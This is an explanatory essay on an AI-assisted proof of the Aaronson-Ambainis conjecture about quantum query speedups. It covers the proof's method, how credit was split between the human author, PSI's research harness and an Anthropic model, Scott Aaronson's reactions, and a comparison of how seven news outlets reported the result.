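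Most of it is their own earlier method, the completion framework. A promise problem has no defined answer for strings that break the promise, and the method fills in the missing answers. Each string that satisfies the promise gets a weight at every position. For any yes-string and no-string, the smaller of their two weights at each position where they differ, added over all those positions, must come to at least 1. Anurag Anshu, Ben-David and Srijita Kundu showed in 2021 that such weights exist with each string's total at most about Q², where Q is the number of quantum queries.

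Each yes-string assigns weights to the positions, and its distance from another string is the total weight of the positions where the two differ. The completed function answers yes on strings close enough to some yes-string and no on all others. With a suitable cut-off, it agrees with the original function wherever the promise holds. Its total influence is at most about Q², and the strings that satisfy the promise have fractional certificates of about the same size.

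The classical algorithm then repeatedly queries an influential bit, as in Aaronson and Ambainis's simulation. As before, δ is the share of strings that satisfy the promise, and ε is the share of those that the algorithm may get wrong. While the algorithm would still be wrong on too many strings, some bit has influence of at least about (εδ)²/Q⁴ on average. Each query reduces the total influence by that much. Dividing the limit on total influence, Q², by this amount shows that the algorithm needs at most Q⁶/(εδ)² queries, up to a constant factor.

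They take only one result from PSI's paper, the guarantee that such a bit exists, which is a special case of the certificate-influence inequality. They prove this special case from scratch, so their theorem would stand even if there were a mistake elsewhere in PSI's paper.

In an appendix they also derive the conjecture about polynomials, after Montanaro asked whether their argument covered it. They ignore the strings where the polynomial is close to its mean and ask whether it is above or below the mean on the rest. This is a yes-or-no problem with a mild promise, so their theorem gives a classical algorithm for it that makes few queries. An inequality from the 2005 paper by O'Donnell and colleagues then shows that the polynomial must have an influential bit, since otherwise the algorithm couldn't predict from so few queries whether the polynomial is above or below its mean.

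The proof of the special case by Blanc and colleagues is only a partly independent check on PSI's argument, because it uses the same table of products and the same lowest term of the table's determinant. They say they know of no way to get the matching by walking from string to string, as one can when there are no heavy positions. Mathematicians can prove that the matching exists but have no simple rule for finding each string's partner, and PSI lists a direct construction as an open problem.

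## Who or what deserves the credit, and how Aaronson felt about it

An AI model came up with the idea of finding the matching in a determinant, but David Turturean of PSI is the paper's only author. Other researchers cite the proof under his name. Huffstutler and colleagues, for example, refer to "Turturean's certificate inequality".

Others divided the credit differently. Aaronson told lay readers that "an AI" had solved the problem, and he ended his post by congratulating Turturean, Halverson, PSI and "of course" Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In its announcement, PSI credited its own research system, running an Anthropic model. Blanc and colleagues write that Turturean discovered the proof by using PSI's system together with the model. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the credit to PSI in *Import AI 480*.

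These people mostly agree on the facts. What they weigh differently is the choice of problem, the software, the model and the older mathematics.

### What Turturean did and what the model did

Turturean explained who did what in an AI disclosure at the front of Physical Superintelligence's paper. AI models produced the mathematical statements. He scoped the problem, built the research harness and ran it on the company's infrastructure. Inside the harness, instances of the model searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, and combined and tested them. Instances also supervised the work and the communication between other instances.

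Turturean then prompted an instance to write a first draft of the results. He reviewed and edited the draft himself and takes responsibility for its correctness. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026), reported, citing PSI's description of the project, that AI models had also generated the formal Lean proof.

Other researchers have made similar arrangements. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who wrote that an OpenAI model had "entirely" generated the main ideas of their new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. They verified, simplified and clarified the result, and they are the paper's authors. In both cases the authors are responsible for any mistakes, as authors always have been, though mathematicians usually admire authors for their ideas.

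It is hard to tell how much help the model had at the start, because "scoped the problem" could mean anything from typing in the conjecture to recommending a line of attack. Turturean writes that instances of the model brought in Reimer's work from the literature. They next aimed for a version of it with fractional certificates, but he doesn't say who suggested those. Lovett and Zhang had connected fractional certificates to the conjecture in 2023, so a person who knew the field could have suggested them in a sentence.

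### The third day

An appendix to the paper lists the ideas in the order they appeared. Several instances first found Reimer's inequality, his Butterfly Lemma and the related inequality of Kahn, Saks and Smyth. They then proposed the main parts of the proof in the order below. Where parts share a number in the last column, the instances wrote down the proofs of those parts together.

| Part of the proof | Order proposed | Order proved |
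|---|---|---|
| Certificate-influence inequality | 1 | 3 |
| Averaging over all thresholds | 2 | 6 |
| Inequality for exactly opposite strings | 3 | 1 |
| Inequality for all pairs of strings | 4 | 3 |
| Determinant inequality | 5 | 1 |
| Existence of the matching | 6 | 3 |
| Averaging over the bits | 7 | 7 |

The instances worked backwards, as mathematicians often do, starting with the inequality they needed and looking for simpler statements that would imply it. The determinant was a late idea, but its inequality was among the first things they proved. PSI reconstructed the order of the proofs afterwards, so parts of it are a matter of judgement.

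The instances had a complete proof on the third day of the run. PSI then asked them to use the proof's intermediate results on other open problems, and they also improved those results as they worked. They lowered the exponent from 22 to 11 by averaging over all thresholds, which they had proposed near the beginning but didn't carry out until they had a proof. Averaging over the bits then lowered it to 7.

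The fall from 22 to 7 makes the improvement look larger than it was. The first proof guaranteed an influence of a constant times v⁸/d¹², where v is the variance and d the degree, and the final version guarantees a constant times v^(5/2)/d⁶, so the exponent of the degree only halved. The first proof's constant was about one in 120 million, and stating the result as a single power of v/d requires raising the exponent from 12 to 22 to absorb it. The exposition by Blanc and colleagues has the same exponents as the first proof, 8 and 12.

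The first proof took two to three days, not counting the later improvements. Turturean doesn't say how many instances worked at once, how much computing they used or whether earlier runs had failed, so nobody can fairly compare that time with the years people spent on the problem.

### Ideas that the model took from people

Some of the credit belongs to people who were not involved with PSI, including Aaronson. In 2008, at about the time he posed the conjecture, he introduced randomized certificates. Blanc and colleagues point out that these are the same, up to constant factors, as fractional certificates, which are one of the main tools in the proof. Avishay Tal, and separately Justin Gilmer, Michael Saks and Srikanth Srinivasan, were the first to study the fractional form.

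The proof also depends on Agarwal and Ben-David's bound on the size of certificates. Physical Superintelligence proves its own version of that bound, with a constant twice as large as theirs. It also proves its own version of a bound on the total change in a polynomial when each bit is flipped in turn, which Yuval Filmus, Hamed Hatami, Nathan Keller and Noam Lifshitz had already proved with a better constant. Using the two published bounds would make the final guarantee eight times as strong. Keller was one of the two people whose proof of the conjecture failed in 2019.

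But the certificate-influence inequality was new. Blanc and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had proved even the version for ordinary certificates, and that all the key ideas in their exposition come from the original proof. The model therefore did more than assemble known results, although it also found suitable known results to start from.

### Was it the harness or the model?

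In his post of 8 November, Aaronson wrote that he didn't know what role the harness had played compared to the model. PSI has a commercial reason to emphasise the harness, since the model belongs to Anthropic. According to The Innermost Loop's *Physical Superintelligence*, PSI is a public benefit corporation with a team of nearly 20, wants to produce "new physics, at scale", and is looking for partner organisations with very hard problems. The piece's author helped found PSI, sits on its board and has a financial interest in it.

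The most direct way to find out would be to run the same model on the same problem without the harness. The model would need the same amount of computing and the same starting instructions, and it could not have access to anything published since November, because the proof is now public. Both versions would need several runs, since a single success could be luck. Running the harness with a different model would also help. If a weaker model also found the proof, the harness would deserve much of the credit.

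Only PSI and Anthropic could run the first test, because outsiders have neither the harness nor the model. Outsiders also don't know which model it was. PSI called it "a non-public Anthropic model" in its paper and its announcement. Clark repeated that phrase on 9 November without naming the model, and 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic had not answered Business Insider's request for comment. Aaronson called it "an internal Claude model", which gives the family but not the version.

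The other evidence is indirect. On 20 November, Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Three days later, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson doesn't mention PSI in connection with either proof. The two proofs suggest that Anthropic's models can solve problems at least as hard as the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture without PSI's harness. However, Anthropic may well have used its own software to coordinate the models, and the models may have improved since PSI's run.

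The experience at Stony Brook could support either view. Huffstutler and colleagues had long thought their completion framework was the most promising route, and had restated the conjecture in its terms in a paper earlier in 2026. In their four months of work with ChatGPT 5.6 and 6, they never found anything that could serve the same purpose as the certificate-influence inequality. Perhaps PSI's harness made the difference, or Anthropic's model was better, or the three had set their AI to work on a route where the missing inequality was harder to see. The people, the models and the method all differed, so the comparison can't separate the causes.

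Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was not among the 372 results OpenAI released on 6 October. "Surely they tried it," he wrote, and he wondered whether it was really so much harder than the problems they had solved. OpenAI had certainly worked on related problems, since the release included a nearly fourth-power gap between classical and quantum query complexity for questions defined on every string, which settled a favourite problem of his from 1998.

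But there is little sign that the conjecture was exceptionally hard. Its proof is elementary, and the Stony Brook version is only a few pages long. If OpenAI tried and failed to prove it, that would count in favour of Anthropic's model or PSI's harness, but Aaronson was guessing that OpenAI had tried.

### Four emotions

Aaronson listed four reactions to the proof. He was satisfied that the conjecture was true and awestruck by the new reality of the world. He was disappointed that people hadn't solved it "before the robots did". He was also fatigued by the endless supply of solutions, and he wondered when anyone would have time to digest them. PSI had told him about the proof several weeks earlier, so these weren't his first impressions.

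He compared this mixture to what his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had felt in October about OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In his post about that release, Aaronson described their nine-year-old son taunting her that a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career. Aaronson thought she could take consolation in having been right that the conjecture was true, which many of her colleagues had doubted, and in the fact that everyone else who cared about solving clearly stated problems was now in the same position.

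Aaronson is a little generous to himself in comparing his position with Moshkovitz's. Few experts had doubted his conjecture, so he had less satisfaction to gain from being right. He had also lost less, because he no longer considered himself an expert on it. The people in Moshkovitz's position were the Fourier analysts and graduate students who had built whole research programmes around the problem, which Aaronson was "both proud and sorry to report".

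Moshkovitz had mixed feelings too. She complained to her husband in text messages that the proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics, and she suspected that there was a more natural one. But she also thought that mathematics might become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could help check and implement.

In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Aaronson as saying that AI could help a researcher who was stuck, but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper that was correct and good. Aaronson was talking about proofs that compare quantum complexity classes using oracles, the subject his own conjecture came from. Fourteen months later, an AI model had proved that conjecture and drafted the paper.

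### Would people have proved it anyway?

Aaronson thought it "very likely" that humans would have proved the conjecture "with some more years". He didn't say how many, and no one can test the claim now, but a fair amount of evidence supports it.

The long history of failure is weaker evidence than it seems that the last step was beyond people, because an important ingredient was missing for most of the time since 2009. Lovett and Zhang's work on fractional certificates dates only from 2023, and PSI dates the preprint with Agarwal and Ben-David's stronger bound to 2025. So people had had all the ingredients for only a year or two when PSI's system started.

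Interest in the conjecture was also growing. Two groups had independently proved special cases in August 2026. Two more preprints followed in September, both covering polynomials whose Fourier coefficients all have the same size. One was by Ivanisvili, who had found the flaw in the 2019 proof. Huffstutler and colleagues needed only four days to turn PSI's inequality into a proof by their own method, so they must already have been close to a proof.

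The case against Aaronson is that the missing inequality was the hardest part. Lovett and Zhang had proposed a similar inequality, but it was false. Reimer's lemma had been available since 2000, and Aaronson had noted the analogy with his problem in 2019, yet no one had managed to use it. Blanc and colleagues don't know a much simpler proof even of a weaker version of the inequality that would still be enough to prove the conjecture.

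Aaronson was probably right if "humans" includes people who use AI, as the Stony Brook team was already doing. A proof by people working without AI seems less likely, mainly because by late 2026 few researchers on such a problem would have chosen to work without it for several more years.

### The rest of November

Aaronson grew both more tired and more awed over the next three weeks. In his post on the Riemann hypothesis, he wrote that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves. He expected this to take years, because they work "only at biological speeds". The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture had been a lucky exception, because four experts finished an exposition of its proof within days of the announcement.

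On 24 November Aaronson wrote that he had been drinking wine, although he doesn't much like alcohol, while waiting to see whether a proof of P ≠ NP would come next. He called his mood "thirsty" rather than sad. The minimum-spanning-tree algorithm by Khanna and colleagues had appeared the day before, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on that problem as well.

The next day Aaronson mentioned a result about quantum proofs that, as recently as 2025, would have been one of the year's best in complexity theory, but now he had to remind himself that it had happened. He wrote that old questions were being "straight-up *answered*" instead of yielding clues one at a time. He didn't mind whether readers hated the companies that were "bulldozing our garden" or were grateful for the wider view, as long as they didn't deny what was happening.

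He now wrote about fear, which had not been one of his four emotions on 8 November, and no longer dwelt on whether people or machines had solved a problem first. He said the past week was very much how he had always imagined an AI singularity would start. He hoped it would "merely" be a singularity for the part of the world that deals with hard mathematics problems, and that he and his children would be glad to live in whatever came after.

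## How news outlets in several countries reported it

People outside the field are more likely to have seen a headline or a few paragraphs on a news site than to have read Aaronson's post or the 60-page paper. Seven reports from six countries, published between 6 and 17 November, give some idea of what those readers learned.

Large international outlets gave the proof little coverage, but Business Insider reported on it, and two Chinese news sites retold its story. The other reports came from smaller sites, mostly technology sites, and one was a short item sent in by a reader.

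### Who got the credit in the headlines

Turturean, the paper's only author, appears in none of the seven headlines.

The Dutch news site WATTBA was the quickest, publishing *PSI* (2026) on the day of the announcement. Its full headline in English is "PSI: AI found proof of 2008 conjecture about the limits of quantum computers". The company's name at the start shows that PSI was reporting its own success. In China, 凤凰网 was just as careful to attribute the claim. Its headline began with the news that an unreleased Anthropic model had taken part in the research, and continued "lab says it proved important quantum computing conjecture in 3 days". A second version, for browser tabs and shared links, adds that the result still awaits independent review.

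The other Chinese report, 环球网's *Anthropic 未公开模型“立功”，AI 助力攻克量子计算重大猜想* (2026), gave Anthropic most of the credit. Its headline translates fairly literally as "Anthropic's unreleased model 'earns a commendation', AI helps crack major quantum computing conjecture". The Chinese expression for earning a commendation normally describes soldiers or workers who have done outstanding service. The headline doesn't mention PSI, which built and ran the system.

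InternetUA wrote "Artificial intelligence proved in three days a mathematical conjecture unsolved for 18 years". Antipov, writing on SecurityLab, a Russian computer security site, opened with much the same poor comparison, "20 years without an answer, 3 days of AI work".

Two headlines understated AI's role, since by Turturean's own account AI models produced the mathematical statements. Swayne's headline for The Quantum Insider, an American trade site, was "AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups". miho (2026), a reader of the Czech technology site Root.cz, used the headline *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*, which describes the proof as "found with the help of AI".

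### Where the reporters got their information

Nearly everything in the seven reports comes from PSI. WATTBA followed the company's announcement and added some background, having written in late October about five smaller proofs in quantum information theory that PSI had found with its AI system. miho also relied on PSI's material and linked to the announcement, the code and the original paper by Aaronson and Ambainis. Swayne used the announcement and PSI's paper.

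凤凰网 and 环球网 credit Business Insider, and 凤凰网 also drew on PSI's description of the project. InternetUA took its story from noworries.news. Only Antipov, who wrote eleven days after the announcement, links to both Aaronson's post and the exposition by Blanc, Docter, Strassle and Tan.

All seven reports date the conjecture to 2008, as PSI does, which shows how widely PSI's version spread. Aaronson's post gives 2009, and either year is defensible, but Antipov kept 2008 even though he had used the post.

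The experts' praise also came from Physical Superintelligence (PSI), whose announcement quoted the four researchers as calling the proof "a huge result". 凤凰网 repeated the phrase and explained that they had written it in comments to the company. 环球网 reported that several unnamed researchers who had worked on the conjecture said the result answers a longstanding question. This is probably the same statement, retold twice, without the researchers' names or the fact that PSI had supplied it.

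### What the reports left out about the theorem

The theorem is about yes-or-no questions on random data, and it measures difficulty in queries instead of running time. The table shows which of these conditions each report mentioned and how it dealt with Shor's algorithm.

| Report | Random data? | Yes-or-no questions? | Queries, not time? | Shor's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WATTBA | Yes | Yes | Yes | An example of a speedup that needs structure |
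| Swayne | Yes | Yes | Yes | An example of a speedup that needs structure |
| 凤凰网 | Yes | Yes | Yes | An example of why quantum computing keeps its value |
| 环球网 | No | No | No | Not mentioned |
| InternetUA | Yes | No | No | Factoring advantage not ruled out |
| miho | No | No | Yes | An example of a speedup that needs structure |
| Antipov | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unaffected |

Physical Superintelligence (PSI) is partly to blame for the gaps. It wrote the first half of its announcement for general readers, and told them that if the conjecture is true, "quantum computers are at most polynomially faster on random inputs". It didn't mention until later, under the heading "More on the mathematics", that the result covers only yes-or-no questions and that "faster" refers to the number of queries.

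InternetUA's account has the same two gaps, and the second led to a mistake. The outlet told readers that for a broad class of problems with random data, a classical computer can estimate a quantum algorithm's answer without an exponential increase in "computation", but the theorem limits only the number of queries.

Most readers would take InternetUA's sentence to mean that ordinary computers can keep up with quantum ones on random data. InternetUA then correctly says that quantum computers may still have a large advantage in factoring, but this is hard to reconcile with the previous sentence.

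miho did better on this point in a much shorter text, by adding that the limit applies at least if one measures speed by the number of accesses to the input. But miho also wrote that it had been unclear whether speedups like Shor's were possible "in the general case". If that means algorithms that have to work on every possible string, Beals and his colleagues had settled the matter in 1998. What remained open was the case of typical strings, and miho doesn't mention random data.

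Omitting the conditions also changed the result that these outlets reported. 环球网 said the proof confirms a long-held view that quantum computers can't bring large gains in every application. miho concluded that they can't automatically bring exponential speedups for arbitrary problems. Both statements are true, but experts had known this since the 1990s.

环球网 also wrote that quantum computers need structure in the problem to achieve "some" exponential speedups. This is so vague that it would have been true even if the conjecture had been false.

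Leaving out the restriction to yes-or-no questions is a less obvious fault, but the result is false without that restriction, because Yamakawa and Zhandry's search problem has an exponential quantum speedup on random data. An InternetUA reader who later came across that problem could reasonably think that one of the two results had to be wrong.

### Small slips in the careful reports

WATTBA gave one of the clearest explanations for beginners. It describes the input as a long row of 0s and 1s and counts how often an algorithm has to look into the row. It then explains why the rate of growth matters. If the number of classical steps doubles with every extra quantum step, 10 quantum steps correspond to about a thousand classical ones and 20 to about a million. If the number grows like a square, the figures are only 100 and 400.

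These numbers illustrate the difference between exponential and polynomial growth well, but they make the theorem look much stronger than it is. In the earlier example with 10 quantum queries, the best limit was about 10²¹ classical queries, not 100. WATTBA does mention that the fixed power may not be a square. It also calls a look at the data a "step", which is unfortunate because anyone who skips the definition will think of computing time.

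Swayne made a similar slip. He correctly wrote that the classical number of queries grows as a fixed power of the quantum number, but then restated this as not needing "vastly more reads". 10²¹ is a fixed power of 10, and most people would call it vastly more than 10. His wording may come from Physical Superintelligence, which wrote that an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one without "many more looks".

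WATTBA also simplified the classical algorithm. It wrote that the outcome becomes more certain with each look, which is true only on average. It also wrote that some position always has a noticeable influence unless the outcome is the same for every input, but a polynomial that varies only slightly may have only tiny influences. Antipov correctly specified that the probability has to change noticeably.

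None of these slips would mislead a reader about whether quantum computers are still useful.

### Who had checked the proof?

On the day of the announcement, WATTBA accurately wrote that the proof had passed Lean's checks and that other researchers were reading it. Swayne wrote that researchers had "reviewed" it, which is slightly too strong because the word can suggest that a journal had asked for the review. The four experts had been reading the proof and had sent comments.

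InternetUA's account is more misleading, although each of its statements may be true. The outlet notes that no peer-reviewed journal has published the work, then reports that the mathematician Jim Halverson carried out an additional check and that the physicist Phiala Shanahan studied the formal version in Lean. It gives no affiliation for either of them, and because they appear right after the remark about peer review, it sounds as if two outsiders had reviewed the work in place of a journal.

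But Halverson had led the project at PSI, so he had an interest in the proof being right. InternetUA may not have known this, because it was retelling another site's story and his affiliation could have been lost in the retelling. Its next sentence gives better evidence. It mentions the four researchers who had solved a special case and were now studying the full proof, but presents them after Halverson and Shanahan, as people who hadn't finished yet.

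凤凰网 erred in the other direction. Its article cited State of Proof, a platform that tracks research, which had not yet rerun the Lean check or confirmed that the paper had been peer reviewed. The article's short description, however, said that nobody had independently reproduced the result. One platform not having run the check is weak evidence for that, especially as PSI had published the code.

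Both 凤凰网 and miho also made the result conditional, with phrases such as "if the proof holds". The proof had passed Lean, so it needed less caution than an unchecked proof, and the lack of journal review was a minor matter. 凤凰网 and InternetUA were also slightly out of date. They wrote on 8 November that the four researchers were preparing an explanation for specialists, but Blanc and colleagues had dated an early version of their exposition 7 November.

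Antipov gives the best account of the checking. He explains what Lean does and notes the remaining risk that the formal statement might not match the original conjecture. He reports that the four researchers wrote a 30-page explanation in four main steps, and gave up some of the sharper numerical bounds to make it easier to follow. He doesn't mention that they used Anthropic's public models while working on it, which readers might want to know because the researchers were checking the output of another Anthropic model.

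环球网 mentions neither Lean nor any other check. Its readers had only PSI's word and the praise from unnamed researchers.

### The Quantum Insider and SecurityLab

Antipov's headline is the most exaggerated of the seven. After the line about 20 years and three days, it continues, "A neural network has destroyed the myth of quantum computers' omnipotence". Antipov's article agrees with Swayne's on nearly everything important, despite their very different headlines.

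Swayne gave the main caveat in his opening summary, writing that the theorem limits "data reads rather than total computing time". He also wrote that the result doesn't settle the commercial value of quantum machines. He thinks its practical use is to point researchers towards problems whose structure quantum algorithms can exploit. This is compatible with Aaronson's remark that the proof doesn't change how people build quantum computers, because Swayne is discussing the choice of problems, not hardware.

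Antipov makes the same points, but later in his article. He calls the meaning of speed the "main subtlety" and explains that mathematicians are comparing how many times an algorithm accesses the data, not how long it runs on a real processor. He says the result applies only to certain yes-or-no problems. He also writes that Shor's algorithm is as powerful as before, and that the theorem doesn't rule out using quantum processors to simulate molecules, chemical reactions or physical processes.

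His text conflicts with the headline in other ways too. He credits a neural network in the headline, but in his first sentence he writes only that AI "helped" to prove the conjecture, and a few paragraphs later that Turturean found the proof with the help of PSI's system. He also writes that mathematicians had suspected all along that no colossal speedup was possible without hidden order in the data, so they can't have believed the myth that the neural network supposedly destroyed.

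Limits proved in the 1990s had already shown, before this theorem, that quantum computers can't do everything. One could still defend the headline because many people believe that they can. Anyone who read only the headline would have learned a true fact about quantum computers, but would have been misled about when researchers discovered it.

Swayne explains quantum queries more carefully than Antipov does. He compares the input to a row of closed boxes and says that a quantum query can interact with several boxes at once but "does not reveal everything inside them". Antipov writes only that superposition lets a quantum algorithm address several positions at once. A beginner could easily conclude that the machine reads them all, which is close to the misunderstanding that Aaronson warns about at the top of his blog.

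A headline like this can do as much harm as a post on X. SecurityLab advertises five million readers a month, while Domingos, whose claim had provoked Aaronson, has 137,000 followers. Neither figure measures how many people saw the story or the post. Many people who saw the headline probably never read the careful explanation in the article.

### Did Aaronson's correction reach the press?

Five of the seven reports came out before Aaronson published his post on the afternoon of 8 November, Texas time, so they could not draw on it. InternetUA published its report about eight hours before him. His four-point summary for lay readers probably came a day after the post.

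Even so, none of the seven headlines declared quantum supremacy dead. 凤凰网 had told its readers that the result doesn't mean quantum computing has lost its value, and Swayne had written that there was still room for practical quantum advantages. Aaronson blamed Twitter for the misconception, and he seems to have been right. Reporters summarising PSI's announcement mostly avoided the error, although a computer science professor had made it.

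Only two reports appeared after the post. miho's, published on 9 November, doesn't link to the post, though miho may well have written the report before seeing it. Antipov's, published on 17 November, links to the post and repeats Aaronson's warning that the proof is no reason to write off quantum computing. Antipov leaves out Domingos and the claim that prompted the warning.

Antipov also made Aaronson sound better informed than he was. Aaronson had admitted that he hadn't yet understood the proof, but Antipov reported that Aaronson hadn't yet worked through all the details.
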